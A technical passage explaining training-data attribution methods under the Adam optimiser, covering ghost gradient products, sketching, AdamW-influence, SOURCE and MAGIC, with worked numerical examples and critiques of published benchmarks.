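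Using the explicit gradient takes no more arithmetic than the contraction, and during training it adds even less work. The batch gradient is the sum of the per-example gradients, so forming each $G_i$ and adding them up takes about as many multiplications as a normal step. The dot products with $R$ add only about 0.6 million multiplications per example. The memory problem comes from keeping the gradients of all layers at once. For this layer, the 16 gradients of a batch take 38 MB, and one can discard them before moving to the next layer.

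Working through the layers this way also reduces the need for the linear approximation. Once a layer's per-example gradients are computed, one can put them through Adam's real update rule and take the dot product of the resulting update with the validation gradient. This scores solo updates or in-batch removal without freezing anything. It involves more memory traffic and is awkward for very wide layers, but it doesn't require storing 16 full gradients.

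For ordinary gradient dot products, *dattri-LLM* estimates the resources that the ghost product and explicit gradients would need for each layer and uses whichever needs fewer. In a test with Pythia and batches of 8, always using explicit gradients took 16–50% longer than this automatic choice for texts of 32 to 512 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, always using the ghost product took about 17% longer. Explicit gradients also raised peak memory 4.8-fold at 32 tokens.

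The contraction repeats its 0.60 billion multiplications for every validation gradient, so 100 queries take about 60 billion per training example. Computing the gradient explicitly takes 0.60 billion multiplications once, plus 0.6 million per query, or about 0.66 billion in total. If only the average loss over 100 validation texts matters, one can average their gradients first and contract once.

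### Reported speed and memory

Ding and colleagues timed their method on GPT-2 Small with batches of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each, on one A100 graphics processor. They compared it with training alone and with their direct method, which computes every solo update explicitly.

| Method | Examples per second | Peak memory (MB) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training alone | 92.41 | 5,179.0 |
| Training with ghost scores | 87.85 | 5,179.6 |
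| Training with explicit per-example updates | 25.58 | 12,965.0 |

The ghost scores reduce throughput by 5%, and the direct method reduces it by 72%. The direct method's extra 7,786 MB of memory is about the size of 16 gradients in 32-bit numbers. Ding and colleagues attribute it to storing the gradients and separate optimiser states, but storing two moments per example as well would have roughly tripled it. They also write that the direct method runs a separate backward pass for each example, one after another. It could score each gradient and then discard it, which would need only about 0.5 GB more than training alone. That version would still be slow, but the ghost scores' memory advantage over it would be much smaller.

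The 0.6 MB increase for ghost scores is harder to explain. If the validation example were a full-length text in the same batch, its input to a single layer would take 1.6 MB even in 16-bit numbers. If the validation gradient came from a separate pass beforehand, storing it would take about 500 MB. Adding a seventeenth text to the batch would also increase the work of each step by about 6%, but the measured time per example rose by only 5%. Ding and colleagues don't say how long the validation example was, how often they recomputed its gradient, or which layers they scored. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how much memory and time it takes to score every layer against a fresh, full-length validation example at each step.

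Other measurements vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that computing first-order gradient descent scores barely slowed GPT-2 training, while computing second-order scores roughly halved its speed. Both were more than 30 times faster than their direct method. Ding and colleagues found a far smaller gap, so the speed-up depends heavily on how slow the baseline is. In *dattri-LLM*, scoring each batch of 8 and dropping the lower-scoring half increased the time per step from 89 to 146 milliseconds when fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The scores used unscaled gradients, and the longer time includes processing a validation example and removing the dropped examples from the update.

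### Random projection and coordinate masks

So far we have assumed that the validation example is known during training. If it is chosen later, we have to store something about each training example, and a full gradient is too big. The usual solution is random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix $P$ with far fewer rows than columns. With suitable random entries, the dot product of two projected gradients equals the dot product of the originals on average.

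Adam rescales each parameter's gradient separately, but each projected number mixes the gradients of many parameters, so one can't apply Adam's rule after projecting. At the first step, for example, the update from one training example alone is the sign of its gradient. Suppose the projection adds two coordinates together. The gradients $(3, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$ both project to 2, but their updates, $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$, project to 0 and 2. The projected gradient therefore doesn't contain enough information to compute the projected update.

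The frozen score is easier to combine with projection because its scaling is linear. One can scale the training gradient and then project it, or store a projection of the unscaled training gradient and apply the scaling to the validation gradient. The second option requires saving Adam's denominators from every step that used an example. For GPT-2, each saved set of denominators takes another 0.5 GB.

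A coordinate mask avoids the difficulty by keeping only a random subset of the gradient's entries. Each kept entry still belongs to one parameter, so Adam's rule and the mask can be applied in either order with the same result. The mask also reduces computation. The entry in row $r$ and column $c$ is the sum over tokens of the $r$th output gradient times the $c$th input, so 512 entries at 1,024 tokens take about half a million multiplications, compared with 604 million for the whole layer.

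However, if a few parameters supply most of the dot product, a small mask will usually miss all of them, whereas each output of a dense random projection depends on every parameter. *dattri-LLM* reduces this problem by averaging the scores from ten masks that don't overlap, each with 512 or 8,192 entries per layer. Together, the ten masks cover 0.9% or 14% of the weights in a 768 by 768 layer. Scores from the larger masks agreed better with replayed training on all three models tested.

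### How dattri-LLM captures optimiser-scaled gradients

The library attaches hooks to a model's layers. A hook is a piece of code that runs whenever data passes through a layer. One hook records the layer's input during the forward pass, and another records the output gradient during the backward pass. The user wraps the existing training call in a single block and leaves the training loop unchanged.

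For Adam, the user also passes the optimiser to the library. Before the parameters change, the library computes the masked gradient entries for each example, converts them into a solo update, and stores only that update. It has to do this during training because Adam's moments change at every step.

For methods that follow an example through later steps, the library also records the moments at the masked entries before and after each update. This is enough to recover the batch gradient that Adam received:

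$$g_t = \frac{m_t - \beta_1 m_{t-1}}{1-\beta_1}$$

If the training code clips gradients, this formula gives the gradient after clipping, which is the one that affected the parameters. A user who also stores the raw masked gradients can later compute the solo update, in-batch removal, the exact derivative or the frozen score for the same entries. All but the solo update also require the step's clipping factor to be stored.

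Some layers fit this scheme less neatly. For the scale weights of a normalisation layer, the gradient comes from multiplying inputs and output gradients entry by entry instead of forming an outer product, so the library stores it directly. This takes little memory because the gradient has only one entry per feature.

### Sketching in OPUS

*OPUS*, a method that chooses pretraining data at every step, combines the frozen scaling with a projection called CountSketch. CountSketch assigns each entry of a gradient to one of $m$ buckets at random, gives it a random sign, and adds up the entries in each bucket. The random signs make the interference between entries in the same bucket cancel on average, so the expected dot product of two sketches equals the dot product of the original gradients.

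For each layer, *OPUS* divides a candidate's gradient by Adam's frozen denominator before sketching it, and sketches the validation gradient unscaled. This is correct for the linear score, since scaling both gradients would divide by the denominator twice. The method also penalises candidates that resemble those it has already chosen. Sketches are most useful for this penalty because comparing any two of them takes little compute, whereas the contraction would need a new matrix $R$ after every choice.

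Under AdamW, directly sketching a candidate's scaled gradient takes on the order of $d_{\text{in}}\times d_{\text{out}}$ operations for a general set of Adam denominators, because every weight has its own scaling factor and its own bucket. The paper's stated count, on the order of $d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}}$, can't be right in that case. For a 768 by 768 layer, the two counts are 589,824 and 1,536. The paper's description of its experiments is consistent with the larger count, since the code first builds each candidate's gradient for a layer by summing over tokens, then sketches it into 8,192 numbers.

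*OPUS* nevertheless reports only 4.7% extra computation. One likely reason is that it scores just 512 tokens of each text, while GPT-2 Large trained on texts of 24,576 tokens and GPT-2 XL on texts of 6,144.

The sketch also adds noise. For two nearly perpendicular gradients, the typical error of the dot product is about $1/\sqrt{m}$ times the product of their lengths, where $m$ is the number of buckets. With 8,192 buckets this is 1.1%, so a layer's sketch can't reliably measure cosines below about 0.01. How much this affected the results is unclear, because random projection is described in one place as off unless stated otherwise and in another as on during scoring. Doubling the number of buckets should have reduced the noise, but in the one comparison of sketch sizes it produced a slightly worse model.

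## Following an example's effect through later Adam steps

The scores so far cover only the step that used an example, but the example also affects later steps. Its gradient stays in both of Adam's moments, so it continues to affect parameter updates. The change it made to the parameters also slightly changes the gradient of every later batch. AdamW-influence, the method of Deng and colleagues, tracks both effects to the end of the run. It extends a method for gradient descent that needs to track only the change in later gradients.

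### How long an example stays in the moments

A gradient's weight in the first moment halves every 6.6 steps when $\beta_1$ is 0.9. The weight of its square in the second moment halves every 13.5 steps when $\beta_2$ is 0.95 and every 693 steps when $\beta_2$ is 0.999.

An example's gradient has weight $(1-\beta_1)\beta_1^k$ in the first moment after $k$ further steps, and these weights add up to 1. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and a constant learning rate and denominator, a tenth of the example's effect through the first moment comes in its own step, about 65% within ten steps counting that one, and 90% within 22. This partly justifies scores that drop the factor $1-\beta_1$, since the full effect has a weight of 1. Examples from the last few steps are an exception, because the run ends before most of their effect occurs.

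The second moment works against this push or adds to it, as in the exact derivative. Summed over all later steps, late in training and with $\epsilon$ negligible, its effect relative to the first moment's is

$$\frac{\text{second-moment part}}{\text{first-moment part}} \approx \bar u\cdot\frac{g}{\sqrt{\hat v}}$$

where $g$ is the batch gradient at the example's step and $\bar u$ is an average of the normalised updates from that step onwards, with weights $(1-\beta_2)\beta_2^k$. The one-step ratio had a prefactor of $(1-\beta_2)/(1-\beta_1)$, which has now disappeared. A $\beta_2$ closer to 1 makes the effect smaller at each step, but the effect lasts correspondingly longer.

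How much this matters depends on $\bar u$. If a parameter's gradients are independent Gaussian noise, later updates mostly cancel, and the second-moment part is typically 14% of the first-moment part for a $\beta_2$ of 0.95 and 2% for 0.999, compared with 13% and 0.3% for one step. If the gradient is constant, the two parts are equal in size and cancel for any $\beta_2$, so a small change to one gradient has no lasting direct effect.

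The running example lies between these cases. We take $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and assume that every later batch gradient is 0.10 whether or not training used the first example. The table shows how far that example has moved the parameter, in units of the learning rate.

| Steps counted | In-batch removal | Exact derivative | Frozen denominator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.335 | 0.488 |
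| All | 0.405 | 0.186 | 0.750 |

Freezing the denominator overestimates the example's effect by 7% for the first step and by 85% for the whole run. The steady gradient makes this a hard case, but accuracy at one step doesn't guarantee accuracy later.

### The gradient descent version

Plain gradient descent has no moments, so only the change in later gradients matters. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, estimate it with the Hessian $H_t$ of the loss on each later batch. Removing example $i$ from step $s$ leaves the parameters displaced by $\frac{\eta_s}{B}g_i$. At each later step, a displacement $d$ changes the batch gradient by about $H_t d$, so the next displacement is $(I-\eta_t H_t)\,d$. The estimated change in final validation loss is

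$$\frac{\eta_s}{B}\; g_{\text{val}}(\theta_T)\cdot (I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\, g_i$$

In a direction where the learning rate times the curvature is 0.01, each step removes 1% of the displacement, and 37% is left after 100 steps. If the product is -0.01, the displacement grows 2.7-fold over 100 steps.

Multiplying from the left lets us score every example in one backward pass through training. We start with the validation gradient at the final parameters and multiply by $I-\eta_t H_t$ at each step. After each multiplication, the vector is the gradient of the *final* validation loss with respect to the parameters at that earlier point. Its dot product with an example's gradient gives the score. A one-step score has the same form, but uses the gradient of the validation loss at the *current* parameters.

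The backward pass uses the Hessian only in products with vectors, which software can compute without forming the full matrix. It also needs the parameters from every step, which take up another 0.5 GB per step for GPT-2. When cleaning image datasets, Hara and colleagues found that retracing only the last pass through the data worked about as well as retracing all 20 passes.

The estimate assumes that the displacement stays small enough for the Hessian to describe its effect. For non-convex losses, Hara and colleagues' error bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, even when the learning rate shrinks in proportion to one over that square root. This is a worst-case bound, but it shows why an example's effect is difficult to estimate over long runs.

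### Data value embeddings

The backward pass starts from a validation gradient, so each new query needs a new pass. In the paper that defines TSLOO for SGD, Wang and colleagues avoid this by computing a vector for each training example, called its data value embedding. This vector estimates how removing the example would change the final parameters. Any later query then needs only a dot product with each embedding.

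To make this affordable, they replace the Hessian with outer products of gradients:

$$H_t \approx \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j} g_j\, g_j^{\top}$$

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, this average would match the main part of the Hessian if the labels were drawn from the model's own predictions. Using the real labels adds a further approximation. Outer products also can't represent negative curvature, so the approximation misses any growth that negative curvature would cause.

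With this substitution, the embeddings obey a simple recursion. Written with the divisor $B$, it is

$$E_i = \frac{\eta_s}{B}\,(I-M)\,g_i, \qquad M=\sum_{j\ \text{in later steps}} E_j\, g_j^{\top}$$

The computation runs backwards from the last step. At each step, it computes the embeddings for the batch, then adds their outer products to $M$. Each later example $j$ subtracts a multiple of its own embedding from the effect of an earlier example $i$, in proportion to the dot product $g_j\cdot g_i$. An early text about quantum computing therefore has less effect if later batches contain similar texts.

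For language models, the outer products can underestimate the curvature. If the loss is an average over the $L$ tokens of a text and the tokens' gradients are roughly independent with mean zero, averaging reduces the squared gradient by a factor of $L$ but leaves the Hessian about the same size, so the approximate curvature is about $L$ times too small.

Wang and colleagues used the embeddings to study the Pythia model, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. Relative to the learning rate, examples' average influence on the final model was very high for a brief period early in training, then low, and then rose gradually towards the end. The recursion predicts the late rise, because fewer steps remain to shrink a late example's effect. Wang and colleagues attribute the early peak partly to large gradients causing large parameter updates. That explanation suits SGD better than Adam,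 which divides by the gradient's usual size, and they list the use of SGD as a stand-in for Adam among the method's limitations.

### Carrying the moments along

To adapt the recursion to AdamW, Deng and colleagues follow their small change to the gradient at step $s$ through the rest of the run. Below, a dot marks a quantity's derivative as one begins to remove the example. Just before the step, all such derivatives are zero. The step itself then gives

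$$\dot m_s = -(1-\beta_1)\frac{g_i}{B}, \qquad \dot v_s = -2(1-\beta_2)\, g_s\,\frac{g_i}{B}$$

where $g_s$ is the batch gradient.

At any step, the derivatives of the moments determine the derivative of the normalised update. Writing $q_t$ for $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, it is

$$\dot u_t = \frac{1}{q_t+\epsilon}\left(\frac{\dot m_t}{1-\beta_1^t} - \frac{u_t}{2q_t}\cdot\frac{\dot v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}\right)$$

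and the derivative of the parameters becomes

$$\dot\theta_{t+1} = \dot\theta_t - \eta_t\,(\dot u_t + \lambda\,\dot\theta_t)$$

At the example's own step, this is the exact one-step derivative from earlier, times the learning rate and the example's share of the batch. Weight decay $\lambda$ has no effect yet, because $\dot\theta_s$ is zero.

From the next step on, the example is no longer in the batch, but the parameters have moved, which changes the batch gradient by $\xi_t = H_t\dot\theta_t$. Both moments combine this change with what remains from before:

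$$\dot m_t = (1-\beta_1)\,\xi_t + \beta_1\dot m_{t-1}$$

$$\dot v_t = 2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\odot\xi_t + \beta_2\dot v_{t-1}$$

Adam's update is nonlinear, but these equations are linear in the dotted quantities. If we stack those quantities into a joint state $Z_t = (\dot\theta_t, \dot m_{t-1}, \dot v_{t-1})$, which is three times as long as the parameter list, each step becomes a matrix multiplication, $Z_{t+1}=A_t Z_t$.

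One can run this forwards from a single example, and stop early if only the next few steps matter. To cover all examples, Deng and colleagues run it backwards. A matrix $W$ with one row per parameter and three columns per parameter converts the state after a step into the displacement of the final parameters. At the end of training, $W$ simply reads off the parameter part of the state:

$$W = [\,I\;\;0\;\;0\,]$$

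At each step, going backwards, one multiplies $W$ by the state that each example in the batch produced, which gives the examples' embeddings, and then replaces $W$ with $W A_t$. (One line of the derivation reverses the order of this product, but the algorithm has it right.)

### What the approximations cost

Deng and colleagues also replace the Hessian with outer products. The rest of $A_t$ acts on each parameter separately, so nothing requires a general matrix multiplication. $W$ is three times as wide as in the gradient descent version, which triples its memory and the computation at each step but does not make the final embeddings longer.

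The method would still be impossible for a whole language model, since $W$ would have about $4.6\times10^{16}$ entries for GPT-2. Deng and colleagues therefore use the random coordinate masks described above. They kept 75% of the coordinates for a small convolutional network, and averaged the scores from ten masks of 512 coordinates for GPT-2 and 256 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A mask of 512 coordinates reduces $W$ to 786,432 entries.

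Small masks also weaken the curvature, an effect the paper doesn't discuss. With outer products, the change in a later gradient depends on the dot product of each later example's gradient with $\dot\theta_t$. Summing over only the masked entries reduces this dot product, on average, in proportion to the share of entries kept, and the algorithm doesn't scale it back up. Even if the 512 entries apply to each layer separately, a 768 by 768 layer keeps one entry in 1,152, so its curvature would be about a thousandth of the intended size. Averaging over ten masks doesn't correct this, because every mask causes the same shrinkage on average. Unless the code corrects for it, the large-model version includes an example's effect through Adam's moments but omits almost all of the change in later gradients.

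If there is only one query, there is no need to compute $W$ itself. Multiplying $W$ on the left by the final validation gradient gives a vector three times as long as the parameter list, and one can carry this vector backwards through the Adam steps with exact Hessian products and no mask.

### Estimating the error without retraining

The linear recursion leaves out a second-order remainder at every later step. For parameter $i$ at step $t$, Deng and colleagues estimate its size as

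$$|r_{t,i}| \sim \eta_t\left(\frac{\lVert\dot\theta_t\rVert^2}{q_{t,i}} + \Big(\frac{\xi_{t,i}}{q_{t,i}}\Big)^2\right)$$

where $\xi_t$ is again the change in the batch gradient and $q_t$ the square root of the second moment.

The first term arises because the loss gradient isn't exactly linear in the parameters, so it would be present under other optimisers too. The second term comes from the squared gradient in Adam's second moment. Strictly, each remainder should be carried through the later training steps, but Deng and colleagues add the remainders up directly for their test. The estimate needs one Hessian-vector product per step and no retraining.

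They compared it with true errors from replayed training. The tests used two small networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at learning rates of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-4}$. Each of the four tests covered all 4,992 training examples. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual size of the error in the final parameters was between 0.83 and 0.89.

The correlation is high, but the examples in each test came from all stages of training. Error has more steps to accumulate for examples used early, so timing alone could produce part of the correlation. The estimate may be worse at distinguishing examples from the same batch. It also gives only the size of the parameter error, not its direction, so it can't show whether a score is too high or too low.

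The estimate drops the constants and the third derivatives of the loss, so its two terms have different units and it can't be read as an absolute error either. Multiplying the loss by 100 would shrink the first term a hundredfold relative to the second but barely change Adam's training.

The estimate also misses the error from the example's own step. At that step $\dot\theta_s$ is zero, so the formula gives zero, but removing the example changes the second moment by a term in $g_i^2$ that the derivative leaves out. This term stays in the second moment as long as any other. In the running example, it is the main reason the derivative gives 0.186 for the whole run instead of the true 0.405.

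### SOURCE: averaging over stretches of training

Following every step requires a detailed record of the run. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, a method that needs only a few saved checkpoints. SOURCE divides training into segments, usually three, and treats the average gradient, Hessian and learning rate as constant within each one. It also treats the random variation at different steps as independent.

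The product over many steps then has a closed form. Suppose a segment has $K$ steps and a learning rate of $\eta$. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the segment multiplies any effect from before it by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. An example used during the segment has an effect proportional to its average gradient times

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

When the curvature is low, the factor is close to $\eta K$, so the example's pushes add up. When the curvature is high, the factor approaches $1/\sigma$, because later steps undo most of each push. With a single segment, the formula is close to the classical influence function, which multiplies an example's gradient by the inverse Hessian.

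SOURCE estimates an average over the random choice of batches, so it doesn't require a record of when training used an example. It therefore gives the same estimate for two identical documents used at different points in a segment, even though their TSLOO values may differ. It can still distinguish stages of training, and Bae and colleagues used it to estimate how data from a first stage affected a model after a second stage on other data.

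The extension to Adam multiplies each gradient by a scaling matrix that is held constant within a segment. This freezes Adam's denominator for perhaps a third of the run. The formula also omits momentum, but that should matter little in a segment much longer than ten steps, because by then momentum has applied nearly all of a gradient's effect. Leaving out the denominator's response to the example is more serious for parameters with steady gradients, where the response adds up over the run.

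### MAGIC: differentiating the whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives every training example an adjustable weight and computes the exact derivative of the final validation loss with respect to all these weights, without using averages or outer products. For Adam, it differentiates through the parameters and both moments. The algorithm goes backwards through training with one vector for the query, as in the single-query version of AdamW-influence, but uses automatic differentiation to get the true derivatives for every parameter. At each step, it adds that step's contribution to the scores of the examples in the batch.

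Going backwards requires the state from every step, and storing every state would take too much space. The algorithm instead stores a number of states that grows only with the logarithm of the run's length and recomputes the others. In practice, one query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so 100 separate queries would take as much compute as 300 to 500 training runs.

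Differentiation is linear, so one pass can handle any weighted sum of queries, such as the average loss over a whole validation set. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, use this to approximate the scores for many separate queries from fewer passes. They differentiate chosen combinations of queries and estimate each query's scores as a mixture of the results. One forward-mode pass per combination provides the information needed to find the right mixtures. They give two ways to choose the combinations, one for recovering the scores themselves and another for predicting the effects of removing data.

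An exact derivative is useful only if training responds smoothly to changes in the examples' weights. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures don't, so doubling a tiny change in an example's weight may not even roughly double its effect. Their simplest remedy is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but then the examples from those steps get no scores. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise found that whether the scores are valid depends on the training recipe. It also reports that the vector carried backwards, which the algorithm never rescales, can overflow over a full run.

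### Exact derivatives and real removal

Even without these problems, the effect predicted from the exact derivative differs from the effect of actually removing the example, as it does for a single step. MAGIC extrapolates linearly from the real run to predict the effect of removal. Ilyas and Engstrom found its predictions nearly perfect after removing a random 1% of the data and noticeably worse as they removed up to 20%. They attribute the decline to curvature in the loss as a function of the weights.

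The derivative again estimates a single example's effect more accurately in a larger batch. In the earlier batch of 400, removing one example with a gradient of 0.30 changes the parameter by 0.00188 times the learning rate over the whole run. The derivative gives 0.00186, which is about 1% too low, compared with 54% in the batch of four. Freezing the denominator gives 0.00750, four times the true effect.

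Large batches don't solve the problem for groups. The derivative for a group is the sum of its members' derivatives, which ignores how they interact. If a dataset contains two copies of a document, removing one may change little, because the model still learns the same thing from the other, but removing both may change a lot. The same applies to a single document that training uses several times. Its derivatives for the separate steps add up exactly to the derivative for removing it from all those steps, but its TSLOO values generally don't add up to the effect of leaving it out entirely.

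## Checking a single step against exact computation

We can check every approximation in a one-step score by recomputing a single training step several times, which takes far less compute than replaying a whole run. The checks below start with the one that needs the least compute. The early checks test only Adam's update, and the later ones also include the curvature of the validation loss.

All the checks start from a copy of the training state just before the step: the parameters, both moments, the step count, the learning rate and the batch. The copy has to hold the values themselves, not references to them, because most optimiser code overwrites the moments in place. Dropout has to switch off the same parts of the network each time. Most of the checks reuse the per-example gradients, so it helps to compute them once and keep them.

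Rounding can obscure the effect of one example. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 3 are $2.4\times10^{-7}$ apart, so if removing an example changes a loss of 3 by $10^{-5}$, rounding the two losses alone can cause a 2.4% error in that change. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* used 64-bit arithmetic for its tests on small models, which avoids the problem. Graphics processors can also give slightly different results for identical calculations. Deng and colleagues found that errors of this kind were small compared with the total. Running the unchanged step twice shows how large these differences are on a given machine.

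### The linear coefficient

The first check treats Adam's step as a function of the examples' weights:

$$F(w_1,\dots,w_B) = \eta\; g_{\text{val}}\cdot u\Big(\tfrac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B} w_i\, g_i\Big)$$

The gradients and the old moments are constants here. Automatically differentiating $F$ with every weight at 1 gives the exact derivative for all the examples in one backward pass. $F$ has to be written by hand, because a library's optimiser normally updates the parameters outside the computation that automatic differentiation tracks.

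If the score uses the exact-derivative formula, the two results should agree up to rounding, and any larger difference means there is a bug. Likely causes are an off-by-one step count in the bias correction and a missing factor of $1-\beta_1$ or $1-\beta_2$. If the score freezes the denominator, the difference comes entirely from the denominator's response to the current gradient. In the running example with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the frozen slope is 1 and the true slope is 0.86.

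Parameters that have never received a gradient can produce undefined values. Their second moment is zero, where the square root has an infinite slope, and the software may multiply that slope by zero. If no example in the batch has a gradient for such a parameter either, the parameter contributes zero to every score.

### Removals and solo updates

The second check computes the Adam update with and without a sampled example's share of the batch gradient. Once the gradients are stored, this takes only a few operations per parameter and no backpropagation.

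The difference between the updates can be turned into a number in two ways. Taking its dot product with the validation gradient tests only how well the score approximates Adam's rule. This includes the error from freezing and the error from ignoring the curvature of the update between the two batch gradients, which the exact derivative also leaves out. Computing the validation loss at both sets of parameters and subtracting adds the error from treating the loss as linear. For a batch of 16, this second method takes 17 forward passes per query, one for each removal and one for the real step.

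Subtracting the update that a zero gradient would produce takes the history term out of a solo update. Whether to use removal or the solo update should depend on what the score is for. In the running example with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the same frozen approximation was 7% too high for removal and 18% too high for the solo update.

If the batches contain clipped gradients, an exact removal should recompute the clipping factor. Keeping the old factor tests the approximation to Adam but does not measure the error from treating clipping as fixed.

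### Every subset of a small batch

The third check computes exact Shapley values, using every subset of the batch. A batch of 4 has 16 subsets, a batch of 8 has 256 and a batch of 16 has 65,536. Each subset needs its own Adam update, but its gradient can be summed from the stored per-example gradients. As with removals, scoring each update with a dot product tests only the approximation to Adam, while evaluating the loss for every subset tests the whole score.

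We did this for the running example's batch of four, with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and a divisor of 4 throughout:

| Per-example gradient | Exact Shapley value | Frozen score | In-batch removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.0715 | 0.0750 | 0.0700 |
| −0.10 | −0.0236 | −0.0250 | −0.0208 |
| 0.10 | 0.0237 | 0.0250 | 0.0222 |
| 0.10 | 0.0237 | 0.0250 | 0.0222 |

The Shapley values sum to 0.0953, which is the real update minus the update from an empty batch. Calculating that difference separately and comparing it with the sum will catch code that gives the empty batch a worth of zero. It won't catch code that divides by the size of each subset instead of by 4, because both divisors give the same updates for the full and empty batches. Adding an example with a gradient of zero will catch that mistake, because its Shapley value should be exactly zero when the divisor stays at 4.

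The frozen scores are 5–6% too large in magnitude, yet their correlation with the Shapley values is above 0.9999. An error that multiplies all the scores by the same factor doesn't change the correlation.

### Separating the remaining errors

The full comparison, between a score and the exact change in loss after removal, mixes several errors. We can separate them by making two changes to the same saved step. One is to halve the learning rate. The other is to remove only half of the example's share, so that the batch gradient changes by $g_i/(2B)$, and to halve the score to match. Expanding the update and the loss shows how each part of the relative error should respond, to leading order:

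| Source of relative error | Halving the learning rate | Halving the share removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denominator's response, if frozen | No change | No change |
| Curvature of Adam's update | No change | Halves |
| Change in the validation gradient during the step | Halves | No change |
| Curvature of the loss between the two endpoints | Halves | Halves |

The error in the third row arises because the score uses the validation gradient from before the step, while the effect of removal is measured between two points reached after it. Using the gradient from after the real step eliminates this error. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* does this, so its second-order expansion has only two correction terms, which correspond to the second and fourth rows.

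To test the loss expansion alone, one can take the dot product of the validation gradient and the exact difference between the updates, compare it to the exact change in loss, and repeat the comparison at half the learning rate. The absolute error should fall to about a quarter and the relative error to about half. If the relative error stays the same or grows, rounding is a likely cause, as Wang and colleagues suggested when their error grew at a lower learning rate. The lower rate should apply only to the saved step, because retraining the model at half the learning rate would also change its curvature.

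Shrinking the removed share is the better test of the approximation to Adam. In the running example with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, removing part of the first example gives these results for the normalised update:

| Share removed | Exact change | Exact derivative | Frozen denominator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.0700 | 8% too low | 7% too high |
| Half | 0.0337 | 4% too low | 11% too high |
| A quarter | 0.0165 | 2% too low | 14% too high |
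| An eighth | 0.0082 | 1% too low | 15% too high |

The derivative's error roughly halves each time, while the frozen score's error grows towards 16%. When the whole share is removed, the frozen score's two errors partly cancel, so it looks slightly more accurate than the derivative. Removing smaller shares shows the error that comes from the denominator.

*Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* reports a test of this kind on two small image classifiers. Pairs of runs started from the same AdamW state and received different batch gradients at one step. The difference between the gradients was then scaled down to a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth. A derivative's absolute error should fall with the square of the scale. The exponent fitted to the three smallest scales was between 2.00 and 2.02 after one step for both networks. A frozen score would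 have an exponent close to 1, because a fixed percentage error shrinks only in proportion to the change.

That test used large changes, each the difference between the gradient of one batch of 128 images and the average gradient of four other batches. If the per-example gradients are mostly independent noise, that difference is about 13 times as large as one image's contribution to a batch gradient, so the smallest scale is close to that of removing a single example.

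### The tests of Ding and colleagues

Ding and colleagues report six correlations between scores, and the quantities being compared differ a good deal:

| Comparison | Pearson correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Adam-aware scores and exact one-step changes in loss | 0.999 |
| Gradient descent scores and the same exact changes | 0.843 |
| Linearised and full Adam formula | 0.980 |
| The same two formulas, 50 samples from the first ten steps | 0.750 |
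| Scores from separate Adam and gradient descent runs | about 0.11 |
| Retraining-based Shapley values under the two optimisers | 0.058 |

The headline correlation of 0.999 probably doesn't measure the error from freezing the denominator. The paper tests the linearised version separately, so the Adam-aware scores in the first row appear to come from the full formula, which uses Adam's real denominator. If so, both sides of the comparison contain the same Adam update, and the comparison tests only the first-order expansion of the loss. One would expect a high correlation after one short step.

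The third row tests freezing. Both formulas compute the solo update's effect on the validation loss and differ only in the denominator. Ding and colleagues don't give $\beta_2$ or the batch size for this test. These largely determine how accurate freezing is for solo updates, so it is hard to say how far the 0.980 applies to other training runs.

The correlation between the linearised scores and the exact changes in loss isn't reported, but the other figures set a lower limit on it. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and the angle between the first and third of three quantities can't exceed the sum of the angles each makes with the second. The reported correlations of 0.999 and 0.980 correspond to angles of 2.6 and 11.5 degrees. If both tests used the same samples, the linearised scores therefore had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the exact changes, well above the 0.843 for gradient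 descent scores.

A further test varied the learning rate from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$. The Adam-aware scores stayed above 0.96, while the gradient descent scores were lower and less stable. Varying the learning rate can reveal the effects of the loss's curvature at high rates and of rounding at low ones. It reveals little about the effect of freezing the denominator, because the learning rate multiplies the exact and frozen updates equally.

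The paper gives three different figures for gradient descent scores. The figure is 0.843 in the experiment and about 0.74 in the introduction, without a stated source. The abstract gives about 0.11 and describes it as the correlation between gradient descent scores and true contributions under Adam, but that number appears to come from comparing two separate training runs, one with each optimiser, which is a different question. The 0.843 is the relevant figure for someone who has trained a model with Adam and wants to know whether gradient descent scores are good enough for it.

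The last two rows are also harder to interpret than they seem. For the last row, Ding and colleagues estimated Shapley values by retraining on random subsets of the data, once with each optimiser. They found a Pearson correlation of 0.058 and a rank correlation of 0.047 between the two sets of estimates. An example's value surely does depend on the optimiser, as they conclude, but noise in the estimates would also lower the correlation. Wang and colleagues list instability among the drawbacks of retraining-based values, because training is random.

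Noise alone could produce a low correlation between the estimates under Adam and gradient descent. If two independent estimates under the *same* optimiser had a correlation of only 0.1, the expected correlation between the Adam and gradient descent estimates would also be about 0.1, even if the true values were identical. The paper doesn't repeat the Adam estimate with different random subsets and batches, or include a second Adam run as a control for the separate training runs, so the size of the optimiser's effect remains unclear.

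### The first ten steps

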